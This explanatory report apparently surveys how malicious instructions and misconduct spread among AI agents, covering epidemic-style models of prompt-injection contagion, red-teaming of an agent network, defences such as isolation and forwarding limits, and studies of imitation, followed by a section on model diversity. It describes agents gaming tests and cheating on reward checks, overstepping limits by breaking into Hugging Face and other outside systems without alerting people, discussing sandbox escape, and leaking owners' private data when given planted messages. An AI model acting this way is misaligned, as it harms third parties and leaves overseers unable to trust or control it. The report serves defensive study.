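The best-known run had about a million agents, and the image reached almost all of them in 27 to 31 rounds. To save computing time, the researchers had put the image in 1,024 albums at the start. Even if every contact had passed it on, starting from a single agent would have added about 14 rounds.

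### When an outbreak dies out

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with an equation for c, the share of agents that carry the image:

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

Here β is the chance that a questioner with the image infects a partner without it, and γ is the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. The first term counts new infections, which require an infected questioner and an uninfected partner. It is divided by two because only half the agents ask questions. The second term counts recoveries.

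When few agents are infected, each one infects β/2 others per round and stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average. The reproduction number is therefore R = β/(2γ), and the infection dies out if β ≤ 2γ. Otherwise, it levels off with a share 1 − 2γ/β of the agents infected.

If one agent in a million is infected at the start and β is 0.8, then according to the equation, infection reaches half its final level after about 2/(β − 2γ) × ln[N(1 − 2γ/β)] rounds, where N is the number of agents.

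| Chance of recovery per round (γ) | Final number infected | Rounds until half that number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 750,000 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 500,000 | 66 |
| 0.4 | 0 | The infection dies out |

Doubling the recovery rate once delays the outbreak and makes it a third smaller, and doubling it again ends it. Counting in whole rounds instead of continuous time adds about six rounds to each figure. Population size matters much less. At the lowest recovery rate, increasing the population from a million agents to a billion would add only 23 rounds.

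In the experiment, agents recovered when newer images pushed the altered one out of the album. Cutting the album from ten images to two reduced the share of agents infected in round 16 from 78–90% to 44–56%. The researchers left open how to design a practical defence that would get β below 2γ.

### Spread by text alone

Text instructions infected no agents in the tests by Gu and colleagues. Later in 2024, Lee and Tiwari infected agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo with text alone (*Prompt Infection*). In one experiment, agents in a simulated town met in random pairs, and one of them was infected at the start. Infecting every agent took about 5 turns on average in the smallest town, which had ten agents, and about 11 in a town of fifty.

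How the agents recalled memories strongly affected whether the infection lasted. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them. The planted text was written to get the highest rating. When it wasn't written this way, it got a low rating, and the infection died out after about three turns because the agents recalled other memories instead.

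Lee and Tiwari also found that GPT-4o ignored the planted text more often than GPT-3.5 did, but carried out the instructions more accurately when it was compromised. A more capable model can therefore be harder to infect and still do more harm once infected. Both models are now old, so these infection rates are mainly of historical interest.

### A network of agents with different owners

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents each acted for a particular person. The agents ran on models from GPT-4o to variants of GPT-5. They became active every few minutes to post in a forum, exchange messages or trade goods, and many had been interacting with each other for weeks.

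In one test, the attacker sent a single message to one agent, asking it to disclose its owner's private data and forward the message. All six agents in the test group received the message and disclosed data. The message then came back to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, using over 100 model calls that the platform billed to the agents' owners. It stopped only when the agents reached their action limits.

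Another attack relied on agents amplifying a false accusation. The researchers manipulated one agent into posting the accusation against a second agent and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented evidence.

Microsoft's researchers also saw early signs of resistance. A few agents began posting warnings about suspicious content without being told to. One wrote a statement about privacy that became a top post, and other agents later repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. When three fake accounts vouched for one another to get information, many agents complied, but one replied that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft gives no attack success rates from before and after the warnings, so it is hard to tell how much protection they added.

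### Is the spread easy to prevent?

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides the most reassuring evidence. The researchers tested ideas and instructions designed to spread through persuasion, first in teams of six coding agents and then in long chains of brief meetings between two agents. In the chains, each agent lost its conversation history between meetings, so an idea could survive only in the agent's files.

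Harmful ideas, such as the supremacy of AI over people, generally spread less well than harmless ones, such as a love of whales. In the coding teams, the AI supremacy idea spread to agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 but not to those on GPT-5.4 or two Claude models. But resistance in one setting did not guarantee resistance in another. When the researchers tried to spread instructions to carry out an action, such as deleting files, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune.

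Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions stopped nearly all infections. The warning still worked when the researchers evolved new versions of the planted text against it. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to remove the text from its files. In the equation above, the warning lowers β and this persuasion raises γ.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) gives reason for more caution. It describes a simulation of personal assistants that had private memories and couldn't contact one another. Their only link was the ordinary files, such as reports, that their users exchanged. An infected assistant could carry a planted instruction in its memory and put it into the next file it wrote, where another person's assistant would read it.

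In simulations with 30 assistants and three infected files at the start, the instruction reached 60% to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, and 90% to 100% of those running on two other models. An assistant infected early passed the instruction to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others.

In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a Luna assistant that read an infected file adopted the planted goal 69% of the time, whereas only 2.94% of hidden instructions succeeded against Luna in OpenAI's tests. The settings differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of attack. OpenAI's figure is an average over many attacks, while the researchers used the best one they had found after 4,002 trial jobs. An attacker who wants an instruction to spread needs only one version that works, so a low average success rate for attacks offers less protection than it appears to.

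The two sets of findings are compatible. The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* ran on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program that by default neither screens what goes into memory nor restricts which public websites an agent can contact. Papadopoulos and colleagues show that a simple precaution can work, and the later experiment shows how far an instruction can spread without one. The files also came through the assistants' own users, which may make them seem more trustworthy than a message from an unknown agent. Whether a warning would work as well against infected files remains to be tested.

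### Connections and shared memory

Papadopoulos and colleagues note that if an instruction is passed on with probability p at each meeting, it tends to spread exponentially when agents meet more than 1/p others. In their chains of agents, p was 55% when the planted text was in the file that sets an agent's identity and goals, which the agent reads whenever it wakes, and 17% when the text was in another file. An infected agent therefore has to meet about two others to keep the outbreak going in the first case and about six in the second.

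How far an idea spreads also depends on how the agents are connected. When Papadopoulos and colleagues let the first infected coding agent contact only one teammate, which could then contact the rest, the idea rarely got past that teammate. One resistant agent at a bottleneck like this can protect all the agents behind it.

Shared memory makes planted instructions harder to stop, because later agents can still read the text after an earlier one has ignored it. Each agent therefore has to resist it separately. Lee and Tiwari found that attacks succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the message history than when they saw all of it, because a single agent that did not pass on the text broke the chain.

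Shared files also prolong an outbreak. In one simulation in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single file was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant had written it, and 22 of the run's 30 infections could be traced to it. Clearing an assistant's memory does little good if it then reads the same file again, just as restarting a camera infected with Mirai did little good while the camera's password stayed the same.

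Over half of the infected assistants infected no others, while the most active fifth caused 69% of the infections. The three biggest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their simulation. Checking the most widely shared files first could therefore prevent many infections with modest effort.

### What the defences achieve and cost

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, argue that separating memory and permissions may protect agents for longer than filtering suspicious text. For example, an agent that reads e-mail from strangers could have no access to payments and instead request them by sending the payment agent a form with fields for the amount and recipient. A number field can't carry a paragraph of instructions, although a compromised agent could still enter a false amount. The form also can't carry unusual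 but legitimate requests, and much of the appeal of language-model agents is that they can handle those.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that four design changes to a six-agent system cut the success rate of planted instructions from 31.2% to 4.2%. If we treat these rates, as a crude assumption, as the chance of passing on a contagious instruction at each contact, an infected agent would have to contact about 24 others instead of 4 to keep an outbreak going. That is a large improvement for a small team, but it may not stop the spread from an agent that writes to hundreds of others a day.

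Provenance checks record where a message came from. Lee and Tiwari labelled each message with the name of the agent that sent it, but this alone reduced successful attacks by only 5%. Marking the text of agents' messages with a special symbol still let 76% of attacks through. Using both measures stopped every attack tested, but Lee and Tiwari had written those attacks by hand and warned that automatically generated ones might still succeed.

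A label also can't show whether the sender is honest or where it got its information. In another of Microsoft's tests, an agent reworded the attacker's request before sending it to the victim, so the message no longer contained any sign of the attacker. Tracing that request would take a log of the whole network's messages, and somebody would have to store and protect that large body of private correspondence.

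Screening what goes into an agent's memory has a different drawback, which is that it can reject harmless entries. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an ordinary classifier detected every infected memory from the main attack but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. An assistant with that error rate would sometimes discard instructions that its user wanted it to keep.

Microsoft's proposals include limits on how many times agents can forward a message and how quickly they can send new ones. A limit of three steps would have stopped Microsoft's test message halfway through the group of six, because each agent forwarded it to only one other. But if each agent forwards a message to ten others, three steps can still reach 1,110 agents, so a forwarding limit works best together with a limit on how many messages each agent sends. Both limits delay legitimate work that passes through many agents. The platform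 has to count the forwards and messages itself, since an agent can rewrite a message or save it and send it later.

Who can impose these limits depends on who runs the environment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes systems run by one organisation, environments that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments without a central authority. A company can immediately limit forwarding among its own agents, but nobody can impose a limit on everyone on the open internet.

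### How realistic are the simulations?

The simulations make spread easier in several ways. Gu and colleagues paired agents at random in every round, so the image never got stuck in a group of agents that mostly talked to each other. In the chains that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied, agents usually had little to do when activated and were already connected to an unfamiliar agent. Agents with their own tasks spread the planted text less, often because the work diverted them from passing it on.

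The same researchers also built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where instructions had to spread through public posts. Their usual method failed. Agents were more suspicious of posts, and unrelated posts diluted the message. The message spread moderately on one model, but only when they combined it with a conventional computer virus. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to start an outbreak but no evidence that any was very successful.

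An attacker may also have easier options than contagion. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that one compromised agent in a coding team often gives access to the whole machine, and that on a social network, flooding the site with posts may be simpler. Contagion becomes more useful when the agent with valuable permissions is several steps away from anyone outside the company. More companies may arrange their agents this way as they give specialised jobs to separate agents.

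Other features of the experiments may understate the danger. Microsoft's test message circulated for minutes, and the longest simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* lasted 60 time steps, whereas a shared document can stay in use for years. Contagious instructions can also arise without anyone intending to write them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a report by OpenAI that, while it was training its own models against attacks, instructions emerged that copied themselves into e-mails, files and chat messages. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulated tools.

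## Agents that copied one another's misconduct in 2026

Bad behaviour can spread between agents even when no attacker has planted instructions. An agent may see another break a rule, conclude that this works or is allowed, and do the same. Something like this seems to have happened in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that no person had asked for.

### From one request for help to 700 attackers

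The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of text called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved, and some of these may have no solution. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they still shared an environment because they could all install software from the same internal package server.

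On 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a note on this server asking for ideas. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed, based on the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the server as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and some were assigning work to others.

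The agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts data and software for AI developers, mainly to find out how the test was scored. They had already worked out the right flags by cheating, but they believed the scoring system would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the attack did not improve their scores.

On 10 July, one agent found login credentials for Hugging Face accounts on the public internet and posted them on the board. Early the next day, it found a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers. METR estimates that the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. For the attackers, the best-shot rule applied, because one agent's success was enough for all of them. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and any of them might have made the discovery.

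Some agents cited their peers as a reason to join in. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission.

A few agents refused and left the board. Others took part but objected to particular tactics. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed a plan to e-mail the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed the plan obeyed. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

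### The damage and how it ended

The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also broke into a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack. Later, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Many of the agents stopped at about 1.30 a.m. UTC on 12 July, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why they stopped. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and began shutting down the tests.

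The attackers' discoveries remained on the package server after most of the attackers had stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material there from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the alert to agents using the package server as a message board, but decided not to stop the test. After heavy use by agents brought the server down on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board. Testing resumed on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for the response understood how important the agents' messages were.

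### Conditions that limit the lesson

OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, so they were less likely to refuse than the models its customers use. OpenAI was not running the monitors it uses to check models' reasoning on these tests. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it based this estimate on the monitors it was using by late August, when it already knew what to look for. In later tests, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and software made the models attack infrastructure over 100 times less often in some cases.

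About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and part of that training took place while agents were already leaving unauthorised notes on the package server. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, also with reduced safeguards.

METR's account has limits too. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied events from 7 to 13 July. The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse them. Those agents made mistakes, and METR couldn't rule out that they had misled its investigators.

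### A German wiki and a British test

In September 2026, Reuters reported that researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) puts the total at 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. OpenAI's agents were apparently taking a web research test, and they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI said the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack. Reuters later reported that the wiki's operator, who had no part in the test, spent hours cleaning up.

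The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents had acted against real people and organisations during its own hacking tests in late July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the AISI report quoted by Willison (2026).

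AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and disabled some safeguards, and had not explicitly told them which online actions were forbidden (Pinsent Masons). Even so, agents took no forbidden action in 92% of runs.

### An experiment on bad examples

None of these incidents shows what the same agents would have done without one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this question, with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Vaid set the design, sample size and predictions of each experiment in writing before running it.

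Each agent received a programming problem and tests for its code, but one test contained a mistake that made every correct solution fail it. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests or tailor code to them, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for example by making its program return the wrong answer the test expected. Software flagged suspected cases, and language models then checked them without knowing which version of the experiment each case came from.

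In one experiment, teammates could read one another's code from the previous round and see whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This gap may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat, because teammates worked on the same problem, and a problem that was easy to cheat on could have led each of them to cheat independently.

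Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the agents saw. The last column of the table below is the first percentage divided by the second, a rough estimate of the share of cheating that would have happened without an example.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | Cheated after seeing one | Share expected without an example |
|---|---|---|---|
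| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 10% |

A bad example therefore had a large effect on all three models, but Luna often cheated without one. The main cause was a sentence telling agents that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Among Luna agents with no teammate's work to copy, 44% of those that had read this sentence cheated, compared with 6% of those that had not.

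An example of cheating can show an agent how to cheat and also suggest that cheating is allowed. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. In one experiment, 96% copied a cheat marked as accepted, but only 68% did so when an added line said an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

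Warnings worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. When an honest agent warned its teammates in the group chat, 20% of them cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had accepted it. In teams with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A warning placed in a note beside an honest agent's code, rather than in the group chat, made almost no difference.

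The effect carried over to new problems, but mostly within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem despite having no examples for it, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% versus 32%. Starting a new session may remove much of the effect if the old examples aren't carried over.

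### Cheating in networks of 256

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the previous round's code from six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code, and the other 191 were free to choose. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

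On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. When they posted warnings, it was 12% after three rounds. About 21 of the 191 agents (11%) cheated in the first round, but only six could see the planted cheater's code, so at least 15 must have cheated without seeing a cheat.

In a further experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when they couldn't see any teammates' work. This suggests that seeing teammates fail can push agents towards cheating even when there is no cheating to copy. A rising number of cheaters can therefore look like imitation even when some are only reacting to the same faulty test.

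The network result also depends heavily on the problem. All 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem. Vaid used only Luna in 14 of the 17 experiments, and every task was about programming. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Luna's high rates therefore don't apply to every model, which also matters for proposals to mix model families.

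### Imitation, shared reactions or like-minded agents?

Misconduct that appears to spread between agents can have three causes. Agents may imitate what they see. Copies of one model may share a flaw that leads each of them, independently, to react the same way to the same situation. Or agents that were already trying to cheat may find one another and work together.

| Cause | Best predictor of who misbehaves | Effect of showing a bad example to randomly chosen agents | Effect of removing the meeting place |
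|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Having seen another agent do it | Many more misbehave | Fewer agents misbehave |
| Shared reaction | Using the same model in the same situation | Little change | Little change |
| Like-minded agents meeting | Having tried to cheat before making contact | Little change | As many try, but fewer succeed |

The message boards provide evidence that some agents reacted in the same way independently. The agent that started the main board didn't know that others had begun leaving messages elsewhere on the same server about five hours earlier. METR also believes that two agents independently invented personal mailboxes on the board. Later, another agent examined one of these mailboxes and explicitly copied the idea.

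The restart in July accidentally tested what agents would do without the old message board, which OpenAI had erased. Some were exchanging messages again about 20 hours after the first new agents in METR's records started. They could not have been copying the old messages, which no longer existed. But they might have learned the habit in training, because their model's training overlapped with the period when the first board was active. Erasing the board would not have removed anything the model had learned from it.

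There is also strong evidence that agents with similar problems found one another. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Agents with impossible tasks had more reason to look for ways to cheat, which led them to the server where others were already exchanging ideas.

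The successful agent had given the others a method they lacked, so imitation may not be the only reason participation jumped from 20% to 90% on 11 July. METR had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They classified 97 as wanting access to the scoring system or information about it, and 21 as mentioning help for their peers. These labels may be wrong, and an agent's stated reasons may not include everything that influenced it. Still, most of the agents apparently had their own motive for joining.

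METR's records cannot show how much the board changed the agents' behaviour, because almost all the agents they cover used it. Those agents would need to be compared with others that had the same impossible tasks but never found the board. If the others tried to attack outside systems just as often, imitation would explain little of the behaviour.

A better test would give agents the same tasks and time, then let a randomly chosen half read the board. Some could see only the technical information, with no sign that other agents were using it, to separate the effect of learning a method from that of following a group. Repeating the test with a different model would show how much of the behaviour came from one model's training.

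Vaid's experiments show that imitation can be powerful, because the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat. In the Hugging Face attack, imitation probably came late. Many copies of one model first had the same reason to cheat, because their tasks were impossible. They then came into contact through the package server, where they found messages offering methods, assignments and apparent permission. If so, warnings and honest labels could have slowed the imitation, but agents would still have needed an acceptable way to give up on a task they couldn't solve. OpenAI says it is now training models to stop safely or ask for help in such cases.

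## Does variety among agents contain the damage?

Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on one research model, so they shared any habit it had learned in training. Mixing models should make any one habit less widespread, but whether that reduces the harm depends on how many agents have to fail before anyone gets hurt.

Suppose each type of agent has a 10% chance of a fatal flaw. If all the agents are the same type, the whole population has a 10% chance of failing. If the population is instead split equally among five types with independent flaws, most of the agents fail only if at least three types do, which has a probability of 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or 0.9%. But the probability that at least one type fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

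| Number of equal types | At least one type fails | At least a fifth of agents fail | More than half of agents fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 41% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 0.015% |
| 25 | 93% | 10% | about 1 in 6 million |

On average, 10% of agents fail in every row. Variety makes it less likely that all the agents fail together, but more likely that some of them fail. A threshold system that breaks down when most agents fail therefore becomes much safer, while a weakest-link system becomes more dangerous. If losing a fifth of the agents is enough to cause harm, the risk is about four times as high with five types as with one, and it takes 25 types to bring it back to its original level.

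The 10% risk per type may change with the number of types. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a monoculture attracts attackers, because the prize can grow with the number of identical agents while the cost of the attack stays the same. With more types, each has fewer agents and is a less attractive target. But the risk per type would have to fall from 10% to 2.1% for five types to be no more likely to produce a failure than one type was. The risk per type could also rise, because five suppliers may each have less money and expertise for security than one large supplier. If it rises to 25%, most of the population fails about 10% of the time, as with a single type.

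### Splitting connected cars among several networks

By the percolation formula for stopped cars, a 1-kilometre, two-lane road with 13 stopped cars per kilometre in each lane has a 0.99 probability of being completely blocked. If the same cars use four separate networks in equal numbers and an attacker breaches only one, the density falls to 3.25 stopped cars per kilometre in each lane and the probability falls to 0.26.

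But four networks also give an attacker four targets. Suppose the attacker tries all four at once, with an independent 10% chance of breaching each. We can find the chance of a blocked road by multiplying the chance of each number of breaches, from one to four, by the chance that the resulting number of stopped cars blocks the road, then adding the results.

| Outcome of the attack | One network | Four networks |
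|---|---|---|
| A given two-lane road is blocked | 9.9% | 11.2% |
| A given three-lane road is blocked | 8.2% | 1.9% |
| Stopped cars reach the density that divides Manhattan | 10% | 0.01% |

Splitting the network makes the two-lane road slightly more likely to close. Two badly placed cars can block it, so even a small breach often closes it. The other two outcomes require more stopped cars, so splitting makes them less likely. Splitting can therefore protect the city as a whole without helping an ambulance that depends on one narrow street.

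Vivek and colleagues estimate that with 20 networks, each serving 5% of the connected cars, a breach of any one would have less than a 10% chance of breaking up the city. The existing variety among car brands is too coarse to give this protection. The four largest manufacturers each account for about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues calculate that hacking all the cars of one of them at rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of disrupting the whole city, and hacking those of two would have a more than 95% chance.

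In Georgia Tech's press release, Vivek also suggests making sure that nobody can hack neighbouring cars at the same time. This would address the pairs of cars that block a road, but it would be hard to arrange because a car's neighbours keep changing.

### Programs written separately

These calculations assume that the types' flaws are independent, and even a little overlap weakens the benefit of variety. If a fifth of each type's 10% risk comes from a flaw that all five types share, the chance that most of the population fails rises from 0.9% to about 2.5%. Adding more types can't bring it below 2%, because that is the risk from the shared flaw alone.

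Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run together, and the majority answer is used. The method works best if different teams make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 test cases, then ran it on a million more.

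Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 tests. They did so in 1,255 tests, including two in which eight programs failed at once.

Roughly half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson did not think unclear instructions had caused these mistakes. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people working separately tend to make mistakes on the same parts.

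Separate development still helped. If we picked three of the programs at random and took a majority vote, the published counts imply that at least two of the three would fail in about 37 tests per million on average, compared with about one if failures were independent. The average program failed 702 times, but one program, with 9,656 failures, accounts for half of all failures. The median program failed 97 times, so the vote was perhaps two or three times as reliable as a typical program.

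Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the researchers accused them of inaccuracies in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper had acknowledged that the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, that the result might not extend to other problems, and that more versions might make up for the shared faults. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions of a life-critical system fail independently. Such systems must fail so rarely that nobody could run enough tests to measure how often two versions fail together.

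Disagreement between two versions can also reveal an error, even if no one knows which version is right. Knight and Leveson describe a railway control system around Gothenburg in which two programs calculate the same result and the signals turn red if they differ. This works well for trains, which can wait safely at a red signal. Robotaxis that stopped whenever two programs disagreed could obstruct a city, and any situation that caused an error in one of the programs would stop the whole fleet.

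### Language models that make the same mistakes

Writing several versions of a program used to be too expensive for most purposes. Language models have made code so cheap that people are experimenting with this again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But the models make some of the same mistakes as one another.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, whose questions mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models shared more of their errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models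 also shared more of their errors, even when their makers and designs differed. If this continues, variety will offer less protection as models improve, although better models also make fewer mistakes.

Some of this agreement comes from flawed tests, according to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024). The paper examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one of them, every model gave the same answer, and on six others, 36 of the 37 did.

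Kim and colleagues also simulated job applications. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had chosen its quarter at random, only 0.3% would have missed out (0.75²⁰). The gap overstates the harm, because some applicants were presumably a poor fit and even perfect models would all have rejected them. But when one model underrates an applicant, the next firm's model may do the same.

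Shared errors also weaken majority votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote can't identify which model is right.

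Models that make the same mistake about Colombian law may not share the same weaknesses to attack, and the experiments on planted instructions suggest that some weaknesses are more widely shared than others. The idea of AI supremacy spread on only some of the models that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested, whereas the planted instruction spread widely on all three models tested in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. Mixing models would have blocked many transmissions in the first case and few in the second. An attacker who can test instructions on several models beforehand will also prefer one that works on all of them.

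### The argument over Windows

The best-known case for variety in computing is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report by seven security experts on the danger of depending on Microsoft Windows. In 2002, Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems and similar software sold in the United States. The report distinguishes having spare machines from having different kinds of machine. A spare helps when a computer breaks down at random, but it is useless against a worm that can infect the spare as well. The report proposes that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

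Enough variety can stop a worm completely. Mirai's reproduction number in its first hours was about 4.3, assuming infections lasted six hours. If a similar worm could infect only one of five equally common types of device, four out of five attempts would fail, the reproduction number would drop to 0.86, and the outbreak would die out. With two types it would drop only to about 2.2, so the worm would still spread through half the population. Limiting each type to 50% of devices is therefore a weak defence against a fast worm. It also doesn't help if losing half the devices is a disaster, because two types with independent 10% risks give a 19% chance of that.

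The proposal was controversial. Daniel Geer, its lead author, lost his job at a security consultancy after the report appeared (eWeek, *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006). Geer debated Scott Charney of Microsoft at a 2004 conference in Boston, where about two thirds of the audience favoured more variety (IT World Canada, 2004). Charney mentioned a recent worm that had infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on the internet and still measurably slowed it. eWeek's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* quotes him as saying that if so few machines can do broad harm, operating systems would have to diversify "not into two but into millions". Mirai's attacks later supported his point.

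Bruce Schneier, one of the seven experts, later shared some of the doubts. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) observes that computers running the same software already differ in their settings, updates and surrounding networks, which helps explain why the Storm worm reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also thinks two systems are little better than one, and gives the example of potatoes in South America, which survive blight because there are hundreds of varieties.

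Software makers can produce millions of variants more cheaply than farmers can. In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would arrange parts of its code differently on different machines, so an attack that relied on one machine's arrangement might fail on the next. This gives variety without a second supplier, but it doesn't protect against a guessable password or a faulty update that the supplier sends to every machine.

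### The CrowdStrike outage

A faulty update of this kind caused the worldwide outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new update made this software check the 21st value in a list of only 20, so it read past the end of the list and crashed the computer. More than 8.5 million machines crashed, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* reports that airlines, banks and healthcare services were among those affected.

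CrowdStrike had run several kinds of test, but they all missed the same fault, much as several of Knight and Leveson's students had overlooked the same case. All twelve automated test cases, and the first updates of this type, accepted any value in the 21st place, so the software never had to look it up. A separate checking program passed the faulty update because it was built on the false assumption that the software would receive 21 values. Several layers of checking therefore gave little more protection than one.

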